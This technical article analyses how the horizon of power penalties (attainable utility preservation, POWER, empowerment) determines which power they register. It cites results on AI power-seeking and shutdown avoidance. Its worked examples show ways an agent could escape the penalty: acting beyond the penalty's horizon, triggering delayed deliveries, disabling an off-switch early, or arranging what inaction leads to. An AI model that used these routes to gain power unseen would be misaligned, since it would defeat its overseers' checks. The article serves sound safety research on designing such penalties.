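# How the time horizon of a power penalty determines which power it counts

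## What power penalties measure and where the horizon enters

A power penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that reduces its reward when an action changes how much the agent could achieve in future. Such penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Some proposals measure what the agent could achieve by the reward it could collect if it pursued other goals, and others by the number of situations it could bring about. For each measure, the designer has to choose a horizon, a point in time beyond which achievements stop counting or fade towards nothing.

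### Why designers would charge for power

Designers often write down the wrong goal. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function, the formula that scores its behavior. Even if the designers correct the formula immediately, the equipment stays broken, and the robot is less able to pursue the right goal. The paper's remedy is for the agent to preserve its ability to pursue a varied set of goals. Because spilling paint or breaking a machine interferes with many goals at once, an agent that does this will probably also remain able to pursue the right goal, even if nobody put that goal in the set.

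Researchers also worry about gains in ability. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that agents maximizing their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture that agents that weigh the far future almost as heavily as the present would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of others. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that an agent with a misspecified goal would very probably resist correction and would compete with people for resources. The theorems cover only optimal behavior in finite, fully observed worlds, and the 2019 paper cautions that trained agents are rarely optimal. Still, if power is useful for so many goals, a penalty on power guards against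 many bad goals without the designer having to name them.

### A robot and three rooms

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, a rule that determines which state follows each action, and a reward function. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state.

A robot is in a building with a hall, a workshop and a storeroom. From the hall, it can stay put, walk into the workshop or enter the storeroom. From the workshop, it can stay or walk back to the hall. Once in the storeroom, it can only stay, because the door locks permanently behind it. Suppose the reward is 1 for every time step the robot spends in the workshop and 0 everywhere else.

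The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, a robot that stays in the workshop collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This is the workshop's optimal value V*, the most discounted reward the robot can collect starting from there. The hall has a V* of 9 because the same rewards start one step later, and the storeroom has a V* of 0.

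The function Q(s, a) gives the corresponding total when the robot starts in state s, takes action a, and then behaves optimally. In the hall, walking to the workshop has a Q of 9, walking to the storeroom has a Q of 0, and doing nothing for one step has a Q of 8.1, since the robot can still go to the workshop a step later. These numbers are the robot's attainable utility for the workshop goal, which is what it could get if it pursued that goal, whatever task it is performing now.

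### Empowerment

Before anyone built penalties on attainable utility, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discussed penalizing an agent's potential for influence. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. It may never intend to spill the water there, but a designer would rather it did not put itself in a position to do so. As a measure of potential influence they considered empowerment, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define as the capacity of an information channel running from the agent's actions to what its sensors later register:

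$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_{n+1})$$

Here the agent starts in state s and commits in advance to a sequence of n actions. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that the final observation provides about which sequence the agent chose. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing among sequences, so empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. In a deterministic world, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach with n actions.

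If the robot can tell the three rooms apart, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in the hall and 0 in the storeroom. In the workshop, its empowerment depends on n. The robot can reach two rooms with one action, which gives 1 bit, and all three with two actions, which gives 1.58 bits. A penalty on gains in empowerment would therefore apply when the robot walks from the workshop to the hall if the designer had set n = 1, but not if the designer had set n = 2.

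Amodei and colleagues did not think the penalty would work as written, for reasons unrelated to n. A button that cuts the electricity to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. A bystander who writes down everything the agent does gives the agent maximal empowerment, even though this has almost no impact. An agent rewarded for having less empowerment also has a reason to smash a vase now, since that removes the option of breaking it later.

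### Attainable utility preservation

The vase problem suggests charging for lost abilities as well as for new ones. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method proposed in *Conservative Agency*, does this. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, goals that the agent is not pursuing and that serve only as gauges. Each has its own Q-function Q_i. The agent also has a no-op, written ∅, the action of doing nothing. The penalty for action a in state s is

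$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

Auxiliary rewards may be in any units, so AUP divides this by a second quantity. When the auxiliary rewards are positive, a natural choice is the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then optimizes its task reward R minus the scaled penalty, with a weight λ that the designer raises to make the agent more cautious:

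$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}$$

Suppose the workshop goal is the only gauge, γ = 0.9, and the robot is in the hall. Entering the storeroom changes its attainable utility from 8.1 to 0, so the penalty equals SCALE and the robot loses the full λ. Walking to the workshop raises attainable utility from 8.1 to 9, a change of 0.9, so the robot loses 0.11λ. At γ = 0.99, the robot still loses λ for entering the storeroom but only 0.01λ for the walk. The locked door takes away the whole future stream of reward, however long it is. The walk only makes that stream start one step sooner, which matters less when the stream is longer.

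The absolute value bars in the formula make AUP penalize gains and losses alike, and Turner and colleagues defend this with an example about shutdown. Suppose the designers would switch the agent off if it did nothing. If the agent hides in the factory instead, it can pursue every auxiliary goal better than it could when switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding, whereas AUP penalizes the gain. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only decreases does. The two-sided version has stayed in use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates it with a designated baseline action in place of the no-op.

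AUP also needs a baseline to compare the agent's action with. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes most approaches of its time as using an inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from the rubbish will afterwards throw the vase away, because an intact vase keeps counting as a departure from the world without the robot. AUP uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. The vase then counts only once, when the robot picks it up. Any power the agent gained at earlier steps is likewise already part of the new baseline.

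### POWER

A designer who does not want to pick particular auxiliary goals can average over a whole distribution of them. The measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER does so. They devised it to study which states optimal agents tend to head for, and a designer could equally put a change in POWER where AUP has its penalty. For a state s,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

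where the expectation runs over reward functions R drawn from the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, over which the agent has no control. The fraction in front keeps the result finite. Without it, values would grow without limit as γ approached 1. With it, POWER reads as an average reward per step.

When each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hall has 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, because the robot can move in one step to whichever room has the highest reward and stay there. The workshop has 2/3 + (γ + γ²)/24. This rises with γ from near the average of the best of two draws towards that of the best of three, because the storeroom is two steps away and its reward counts for little when γ is small.

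| Room | Empowerment, n = 1 | Empowerment, n = 2 | POWER, γ = 0.1 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Workshop | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.671 | 0.738 |
| Storeroom | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.500 | 0.500 |

POWER and the AUP penalty can disagree even when they use the same goals and the same γ. If an action makes the agent better at one goal and equally worse at another, the two changes cancel in POWER, which averages over goals, but AUP adds their absolute values.

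### Cutoffs, discounts and the effective horizon

Empowerment's horizon is n, while the horizon in AUP and POWER depends on the γ inside every V* and Q. Attainable utilities can instead use a cutoff H, which counts the rewards of the next H steps at full value and ignores later ones. The 2018 version of AUP similarly used fixed periods, called epochs.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats cutoffs and discounting as two ways to weight future time steps. A cutoff drops the weights to zero after a set step, while a discount shrinks them by the same proportion at every step, so they never reach zero. In the robot example, as the designer lengthens the horizon, the storeroom starts to count toward the workshop's empowerment all at once but toward its POWER gradually. Empowerment is also narrower than a sum cut off at H, because it counts only the observation after the last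 action, not the states along the way.

Discounting has no fixed last step, so researchers describe its reach by an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) calls this a common rule of thumb and gives the example of γ = 0.99, where the agent takes about 100 future steps into account. For γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, and for γ = 0.996, the default in the 2019 AUP experiments, it is 250. A small change in γ can therefore change the effective horizon a lot. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 triples it, from 33 steps to 100.

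Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At all three of these settings, a reward exactly that far away keeps between 35% and 37% of its undiscounted value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines a stricter horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total weight. With ε at 1%, that number is 44 steps for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 1,149 for γ = 0.996.

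The horizon is counted in steps, so its length in time depends on how long each step lasts. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 100 time units if the controller acts every 10 units, but only 10 if it acts every unit. A designer who makes an agent act more often without changing γ therefore shortens the time the penalty covers.

### The agent's own horizon

An agent under a power penalty has two horizons. The penalty horizon sets how much of the future counts toward the auxiliary values, and the planning horizon sets how far ahead the agent looks when planning its task. The planning horizon affects behavior on its own. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ². An agent goes right at intermediate values of γ and left when γ is very small or very large.

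The basic learning rule for AUP uses the same discount factor, γ, for the task and the auxiliary values, but the two can differ. In the 2019 experiments, most of the agents planned 9 steps ahead, while their auxiliary values used γ = 0.996. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and at that γ a reward 20 steps away keeps 92% of its value, so the penalty barely discounted anything the agent could reach. Planning with a shorter horizon than the one used to judge the result can be useful. *POMRL* (2022) analyzes agents that must estimate how their world works from data, and finds that with little data the best discount factor for planning is lower than the one used for evaluation.

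The opposite mismatch, where the agent plans further ahead than the penalty reaches, is the dangerous one. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead under a penalty with a reach of 10 can aim for power that arrives at step 50, and the penalty will register very little of it. A longer penalty horizon would capture more of this power, but no setting is long enough to capture all of it. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes a similar argument about tasks. It states that discounting only seems to spare the designer an arbitrary choice of horizon, which it calls "an illusion", and that for every effective horizon some task needs a longer one. The same reasoning applies to power, since an agent can always take longer to acquire it than a given n, H or γ allows for.

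## How a cutoff or a discount weighs power many steps away

An agent takes 50 actions to reach power that is 50 steps away, and the penalty applies to each action. The agent's total penalty depends on how much of the distant power counts at each step and on how the agent weighs future penalties.

### A corridor of 50 steps

Suppose a corridor of N steps leads to a room. The only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every time step the agent spends in the room, however long it stays, and 0 everywhere else. The agent can walk forward, walk back or stand still, and nothing else moves.

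From d steps away, the agent can start collecting after d steps, so its attainable utility is γ^d/(1−γ). If it stands still for one step, it starts collecting one step later. The penalty for walking from distance d to distance d−1 is therefore

$$Q(d,\text{walk}) - Q(d,\varnothing) = \frac{\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\gamma^{d+1}}{1-\gamma} = \gamma^{d}$$

By walking, the agent gains exactly one extra reward d steps from now, which is worth γ^d today after discounting. The robot's walk from the hall to the workshop matches a corridor with d = 1, so its attainable utility changed by 0.9.

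With N = 50, the penalty for the first step is 0.005 at γ = 0.9 and 0.82 at γ = 0.996. AUP then divides these penalties by SCALE, which changes how different horizons compare.

If a cutoff of H = 20 replaces the discount, attainable utility becomes the number of rewards the agent can collect in the next 20 steps. From 21 or more steps away, that number is zero whether the agent walks or stands still, so the first 30 steps incur no penalty. From 20 steps away, an agent that walks arrives just in time to collect one reward, while an agent that stands still for a step collects none. Each of the last 20 steps adds one reward in this way and incurs a penalty of 1.

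| Unscaled penalty | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.996 | H = 20, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0 |
| First 30 steps together | 1.05 | 26.0 | 0 |
| Last 20 steps together | 7.91 | 19.2 | 20 |
| Whole corridor | 8.95 | 45.2 | 20 |

Under the cutoff, the agent still incurs a total penalty of 20 on its way to the room. So when it has to take the last steps itself, the cutoff delays the penalty but doesn't remove it. The total is smaller than under a longer cutoff, since with H = 50 the agent would be penalized 1 at every step, or 50 for the whole corridor. A discount of 0.9 has a similar but more gradual effect, with 88% of the total penalty falling on the last 20 steps.

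Postponing the penalty still matters, because an overseer who treats it as a warning signal would see zeros for 30 steps and have only 20 steps left to react. An agent that has some other reason to walk down the corridor can also get within 21 steps of the room without being penalized. Both points are inferences from the arithmetic, but they also apply to other sequences of steps, such as building the parts of a machine that works only once it is complete, or collecting the permissions needed to use an account one by one.

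A short horizon also increases the penalty for nearby effects. In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues found that low values of γ led to a substantial penalty for movement alone, because the auxiliary values then depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. Shortening the horizon can therefore discourage an agent from crossing a room while barely penalizing the first steps of a long plan to gain power.

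### Splitting a plan into small steps

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the penalty is at most 0.9 for any step and almost zero for the first. Such small penalties raise the objection that an agent could acquire any amount of power with little total penalty by dividing the work into small enough steps. Turner considered this objection in 2018, when he first proposed AUP, and answered it with the triangle inequality.

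The 2018 version measures each action at the end of the plan. If the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, the agent imagines four futures. In one it does nothing for three steps. In the next it opens the door and then waits, in the next it also walks across before waiting, and in the last it carries out the whole plan. Call the attainable utility for some goal at the end of these futures v₀, v₁, v₂ and v₃. The penalty for opening the door is |v₁ − v₀|, the penalty for walking is |v₂ − v₁|, and the penalty for sitting down is |v₃ − v₂|. For a plan of n actions, the triangle inequality gives

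$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|v_k - v_{k-1}\right| \;\ge\; \left|v_n - v_0\right|$$

so the agent pays at least as much for the parts as it would have paid for the whole plan in a single action. If it divides one action into several smaller ones, it only inserts more values between v_{k−1} and v_k, and the sum stays the same or grows.

The corridor is a case where the total penalty stays the same. Suppose the agent had a button that moved it from the start of the corridor to the room in one step. The penalty for pressing it would equal the total for the 50 separate steps, which is 8.95 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at H = 20.

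The sum of absolute changes grows when attainable utility goes up and down. Suppose the four values in the door example are 0.50, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.55. The whole plan changes attainable utility by 0.05, but the agent's total penalty is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35. Undoing a change cannot reduce this total, because absolute values are never negative. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, an agent that steps into the room and out again gets a penalty of 1.8, even though it ends up where it began.

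In a later comment on the 2018 post, Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, acknowledged that finer actions "could arbitrarily drive up the penalty". He tentatively reported a new form of the long-term penalty that seems to converge to the same value however the actions are divided. So the inequality prevents small steps from lowering the total penalty, but in the original version they could still raise it by any amount.

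The inequality also protects less than it may seem to, because it compares the sum of the penalties with |v_n − v₀|, which is measured with the same horizon. If the result lies beyond that horizon, |v_n − v₀| is itself close to zero. Under a cutoff of 20, the agent that walks 29 steps down the corridor stops 21 steps from the room. Its attainable utility was 0 at the start and is still 0, so the inequality guarantees only that its total penalty is at least 0, and the total is in fact 0. At γ = 0.9, its penalties add up to 0.94 of the 8.95. Adding the penalties cannot restore what each measurement left out. This follows from the inequality, but Turner's argument does not address it directly, because the 2018 version set the horizon for attainable utility at least as long as the period over which the agent planned.

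The inequality also requires the baseline at each step to match the result of the step before. In the 2018 version, the future in which the agent opens the door and waits is both the result of opening the door and the baseline for walking. The one-step comparison in the 2019 version has the same property in the corridor, since an agent that stands still stays where it is. In a world that changes while the agent does nothing, the baseline can differ from the previous result, and then the inequality gives no guarantee. One reader of the 2018 post raised a related problem, imagining an agent that can seize control in 100 steps and first builds a device that reacts if the agent does not carry out its plan. The worry is that by arranging the consequences of doing nothing, an agent can shrink the difference between acting and not acting at every one of the 100 steps.

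Counting the total penalty also protects better than limiting the penalty of each action, because small enough actions stay under any such limit. Suppose the designer forbids any action with an unscaled penalty above 0.1. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, this rule lets the agent take 29 steps and stops it 21 steps from the room. Now let the agent act ten times as often, with steps a tenth as long, and adjust γ and the reward per step so that a minute counts as much as before. The corridor now has 500 steps, each with a penalty below 0.1, so the agent can reach the room without breaking the rule. The total penalty barely changes, from 8.95 to 9.39.

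The 2018 version limited the total penalty, while the 2019 version keeps no running total. In the 2018 version, the agent divided all its plan's penalties by an impact budget and subtracted them from its task utility, which lay between 0 and 1. If the scaled penalties added up to more than 1, doing nothing was always better. The agent also carried past penalties forward until the end of each epoch, so it could not escape them by replanning partway through.

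### How γ can reverse a ranking of power

In the corridor, a short horizon makes the penalty for approaching power too small, but the penalty is still above zero and rises as the agent gets closer. When the agent can choose between two kinds of power, γ can also change which one counts as greater.

As a second illustration, take two states, A and B. From A, the agent can move in one step to any of 4 absorbing states, which it can never leave, like the locked storeroom. From B, it must pass through a fixed sequence of 5 states, and from the last it can move to any of 20 absorbing states. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

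The best of k such draws averages k/(k+1). From A, the agent goes to the best of its 4 states and stays there, so A has a POWER of 4/5 = 0.8 at every γ. For B, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, an earlier version of their paper on optimal policies, prove the formula that applies. If the agent has to pass through ℓ forced states, then

$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma) = (1-\gamma^{\ell})\,\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(s_\ell,\gamma)$$

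where s₀ is the state at the start and s_ℓ is the last forced state, where the agent's choice begins. The 1/2 is the average reward of a state that the agent did not choose. B's POWER is thus a weighted average of having no choice and having the choice among 20, and γ sets the weights. With ℓ = 5 and a POWER of 20/21 at the junction, B has 0.5 + 0.452γ⁵. This equals 0.8 at γ ≈ 0.92, which is an effective horizon of about 13 steps.

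| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| POWER, γ = 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.514 |
| POWER, γ = 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.767 |
| POWER, γ = 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.930 |
| Empowerment, n = 5 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Empowerment, n = 6 | 2 bits | 4.32 bits |

At γ = 0.9, an agent told to prefer the less powerful of two states would choose B. A penalty on gains in POWER would be zero for moving from A to B, because the move lowers the agent's POWER by 0.033. At γ = 0.99, the same move raises it by 0.13.

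At γ = 0.9, A ranks higher than B no matter how many absorbing states lie behind B's corridor of five forced states. Rewards never exceed 1, so even an unlimited number would give B at most 0.5 + 0.5γ⁵, which is 0.795. The length of the corridor matters far more. With 50 forced states instead of 5, B overtakes A only at γ ≈ 0.992, an effective horizon of about 122 steps, which is nearly two and a half times the delay.

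Turner and colleagues give a smaller example of the same kind. One state lets the agent choose immediately between two states where it can remain, and another makes it wait one step before choosing among three such states. The second state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. They also show that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, delays of any fixed length stop affecting POWER, and a state from which the agent can reach another state has at least as much POWER as that other state.

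Empowerment ranks B above A much earlier, at n = 6, because it does not account for the five steps without a choice. A sum with a cutoff and no discount, averaged over its H steps, ranks B above A from H = 15. The ranking of the same two states thus reverses at three different settings, so a designer cannot reuse a safe horizon for one measure with another.

A state's empowerment may not approach a limit as the horizon n grows. Turner and colleagues give an example in which it depends on whether n is odd or even. This can happen at a hub with four spokes, if the agent has to move at every step and each spoke leads only back to the hub. After an odd number of actions, the agent can be in any of four places, which gives 2 bits. After an even number, it is always back at the hub, which gives 0 bits, so raising n from 21 to 22 would eliminate the hub's empowerment. The hub's POWER does approach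 a limit, 0.65 with uniform rewards, because POWER counts the states along the way.

### When the agent plans further ahead than the penalty reaches

The penalties for the corridor have so far been plain sums, but an AUP agent in the 2019 version maximizes a discounted sum. Turner and colleagues define its problem as a new MDP in which the penalized reward replaces the task reward and γ stays the same, so the agent discounts later penalties just as it discounts later rewards. The following calculation uses these definitions, again without SCALE, and the sources do not report it as a result.

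Suppose the agent's own task also gives a reward of 1 per step in the room, and the agent is at the start of the corridor, 50 steps away. It will take the step from distance d after 50 − d other steps, so it multiplies that step's penalty of γ^d by γ^(50−d). Seen from the start, each step therefore has a penalty of γ^50, and all 50 steps have a total penalty of 50γ^50. At γ = 0.9 this total is 0.26, although the penalties the agent receives on the way to the room add up to 8.95.

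The discount shrinks the reward for the walk by the same factor as the penalty, to γ^50/(1−γ), or 0.05 at γ = 0.9. The factor γ^50 therefore cancels, and the agent takes the walk only if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), exceeds λ times the length of the corridor. At γ = 0.9, any λ above 0.2 keeps the agent where it is. So when the agent and the penalty share the same γ, discounting later penalties does not by itself create a loophole.

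The cancellation fails when the agent and the penalty have different horizons. An agent that plans with γ = 0.99 under a penalty with γ = 0.9 weighs a reward 50 steps away at 61% of its value, while the penalty counts that reward at 0.5%. The table gives the discounted totals at the start of the corridor, with λ = 1, and the λ above which the agent prefers to stand still.

| Agent plans with | Penalty looks ahead with | Reward for the walk | Penalties for the walk | λ that deters the agent |
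|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.99 | 60.5 | 30.3 | 2.0 |
| γ = 0.99 | H = 20 | 60.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | 60.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.996 | 0.05 | 8.4 | 0.006 |

For an agent that plans with γ = 0.99, shortening the penalty's effective horizon from 100 steps to 10 cuts the penalty for the walk to a fifth. The designer could make up for this by raising λ from 2 to 10, but λ multiplies every other penalty as well. The penalty for each harmless move near an auxiliary goal would then be five times as large, and a short horizon already penalizes those moves the most.

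The gap between the required values of λ widens with distance. If the corridor is 100 steps long and both horizons use γ = 0.99, a λ of 1 deters the agent. This is half of what the shorter corridor needs, because the agent incurs the penalty over twice as many steps relative to the reward. If the penalty uses γ = 0.9, the required λ stays at 10. Beyond the first few dozen steps from the room, a longer corridor adds almost nothing to the total penalty, so a designer cannot rely on distance to raise the penalty for gaining power.

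A penalty's horizon can differ from the agent's planning horizon if a design sets the two separately. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses one discount factor, γ_r, for how hard it is to reach a state and another, γ, for the agent's rewards, and the formula lets them differ. The 2018 version of AUP linked the two horizons. It required a horizon for attainable utility at least as long as the epoch, and the agent planned only to the end of the epoch, for which Turner suggested a length such as 100 years. Such an agent has no use for power it could exploit only after the epoch ends, so the penalty horizon covers everything the agent can plan for.

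The rule is harder to follow when both horizons are infinite, because even a small change in γ can alter what the agent chooses. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper on farsighted agents that for any reward function, the set of optimal policies changes only a finite number of times as γ rises towards 1. But they also show that for any γ below 1, there are reward functions whose optimal policies change at some higher γ. An example is a goal that gives slightly more reward in a distant state than in a near one. An agent whose planning γ is only slightly above the penalty's can therefore prefer a more distant source of power that it would have passed over at the penalty's γ.

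The reverse mismatch, in the last row of the table, makes the agent more cautious. Most of the agents in the 2019 experiments were of this type. In the corridor, such an agent would incur a penalty of 0.82 for a first step towards a room that its plans do not reach. It would not set out for the room on purpose, but it would be penalized whenever its task took it in that direction. The penalty makes the agent less efficient, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid getting close to distant power by accident.

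In all of these calculations, the agent itself takes the last steps toward power, and a short-horizon penalty finally applies during those steps. If something else takes them, such as a process the agent has started, the delayed penalty may never apply.

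## Power that arrives later without further action

Suppose a robot can order a machine for its factory, and the supplier delivers it D steps later whatever the robot does in the meantime. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 for every time step the machine is in the factory and 0 otherwise. The robot can place the order at any time, and a second order adds nothing. When a robot walks down a corridor toward power, AUP can penalize each step, but here the robot takes only one step toward the power, which is placing the order.

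### Why nothing registers after the order

With a cutoff of H = 20 and a delivery time of D = 200, the penalty for placing the order is zero, because no reward falls within the next 20 steps whether the robot orders or does nothing. After 180 steps, the delivery comes within the cutoff and the robot's attainable utility starts to rise. The penalty stays at zero because the machine will now arrive even if the robot does nothing, so the stepwise inaction baseline includes the delivery. The robot ends up with the machine and a total penalty of 0, whereas walking 200 steps to the same reward would have incurred a penalty of 20.

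*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same failure with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground and breaks, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

The penalty can even discourage the robot from canceling the order. AUP does not penalize the robot for placing it, but if the robot cancels 10 steps before delivery, its attainable utility falls from 11 to 0 and AUP applies a penalty of 11.

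A discount always counts some of the delivery's value, but it doesn't solve the problem. If the robot does nothing now, it can order one step later and lose only one reward, so the penalty for ordering now is γ^D, the same as for a step taken D steps from the room in the corridor. With D = 200 and γ = 0.996, the penalty is 0.45. If AUP compared ordering with never ordering, the penalty would be the whole value of the delivery, γ^D/(1−γ), or 112.

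The delay accounts for little of this gap, since a reward 200 steps away keeps 45% of its value at this γ. The penalty is small mainly because Q(s,∅) is the value of doing nothing for one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal optimally. The optimal policy orders the machine straight away, so the baseline already includes nearly all the power the penalty should count. A longer horizon widens the gap, because the one-step penalty can never exceed 1, however valuable the machine becomes. At γ = 0.9999, the one-step penalty is 0.98, while the comparison with never ordering gives about 9,800.

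If the robot's task also rewards having the machine, placing the order earns the robot a reward of 112 and a penalty of 0.45λ, ignoring SCALE. The designer would need a λ above 250 to deter the order. A λ of 1.25 is enough to deter a walk of 200 steps at the same γ.

If the supplier's offer is about to expire, however, doing nothing means never getting the machine, so a discounted penalty counts the full 112. A penalty with a cutoff of 20 still counts nothing, because the machine arrives after the cutoff. A cutoff can therefore miss power that arrives too late, and a discounted penalty can miss power that the robot could have gained just as well by acting one step later.

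### The off-switch calculation

Turner and colleagues found the second problem in an example with almost no delay. Their auxiliary reward is 1 for every step in which the agent is switched on. The agent shuts down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps. They value disabling the switch at the first step at 1/(1−γ) and doing nothing at that step at γ/(1−γ), so the penalty is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with shutdown instead would give a penalty of 1/(1−γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996.

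By the rules of the example, the penalty should arguably be 0, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch stays on throughout and loses no reward by waiting. The argument holds with either number, since both are much smaller than 250.

Turner and colleagues explain that the one-step comparison penalizes too little when the best policy for the auxiliary goal would produce the same gain at the next step, so an agent can lower its penalty by acting early. Their agent that used only this comparison failed the off-switch test for that reason. At the second step, doing nothing leads to shutdown, so disabling the switch would carry a penalty of 249. The agent avoided this penalty by disabling the switch at the first step, when doing nothing would still have left it another chance to disable it.

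### Simulating inaction after the action

The 2019 paper's remedy is the no-op rollout. The agent uses a model of its environment to simulate two futures. In one it takes the action and then does nothing for several steps, and in the other it does nothing from the beginning. It then compares the attainable utilities at the end of each. In the off-switch example, the agent is on at the end of one future and off at the end of the other, so the penalty is large.

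For the machine, suppose the agent compares the two futures L steps after the moment of choice. If it ordered, the machine is now D − L steps away. If it waited, it can still order, and the machine is D steps away. The discounted penalty is (γ^(D−L) − γ^D)/(1−γ) until the delivery and constant after that. With D = 200, the values are:

| Steps from the choice to the comparison | Penalty, γ = 0.996 | Penalty, H = 20 |
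|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 55 | 0 |
| 180 | 119 | 1 |
| 200 | 138 | 20 |
| 400 | 138 | 20 |

Under a cutoff, the rollout's length adds to the penalty's reach, so the penalty counts the machine only if L + H is at least D. Under a discount, each additional step of the rollout before delivery raises the penalty, but a short rollout still leaves out most of the machine's power.

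Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated inaction up to time step 9. The length of the rollout did not affect the results as long as the relevant interaction had time to take place, and the designers knew how soon that would be in those small worlds. Without knowing how long a process takes to deliver power, a designer can't tell whether a rollout is long enough. With D = 200, a rollout to step 9 registers 4.1 of a possible 138.

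A single comparison at the end of the rollout also misses anything that happens afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposes comparing the two futures at every step and adding up the results with a discount. It replaces the attainable utility V of a state with a rollout value,

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V(s_{t+k})$$

where s_{t+k} is the state after k steps of inaction. If both this sum and V itself use the same γ, the penalty for ordering the machine works out at Dγ^(D−1). This is 90 for D = 200 and γ = 0.996, which is 200 times the one-step figure. The designer no longer has to guess when to compare, but the discount still limits how far ahead the penalty can register anything. At a delivery time of 1,000 steps the penalty is down to 18, and at 2,000 steps it is 0.7.

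Both forms of rollout require a model that predicts what happens while the agent does nothing. To compute the sum over all steps, the experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* used a perfect model and a shortcut that works only in a deterministic environment. The off-switch environment isn't deterministic, so the paper has no results there for the stepwise baseline. Turner had already run into the need for a model in 2018, when he noted that agents trained with ordinary Q-learning could not compare the results of waiting more than one step.

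A rollout of pure inaction is also misleading for actions that make sense only as part of a sequence. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can jump but, in the simulated future, cannot do anything to land. The paper suggests rolling out a different policy, such as the agent's current one. This would give a more realistic forecast, but the model would have to predict the results of all the agent's actions, and the penalty would depend on the policy it is meant to change.

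Keeping the no-ops, however, makes the agent assume it will stop after each action, so it has to avoid plans that would do damage if someone switched it off halfway. Turner counted this as an advantage of the 2018 version. He also listed a drawback, that some plans with little overall impact begin with steps that would have a large impact if the agent stopped there.

In environments where doing nothing leads to disaster, a longer rollout can make a penalty count less power, rather than more as intended. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes an agent driving a car along a winding road, where a no-op at any point causes a crash. The agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car is wrecked in the baseline anyway. Similarly, if the agent gains access to equipment in the car and the rollout is long enough to include the crash, the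 crash destroys the equipment in both futures, so the comparison could miss the power it gave the agent.

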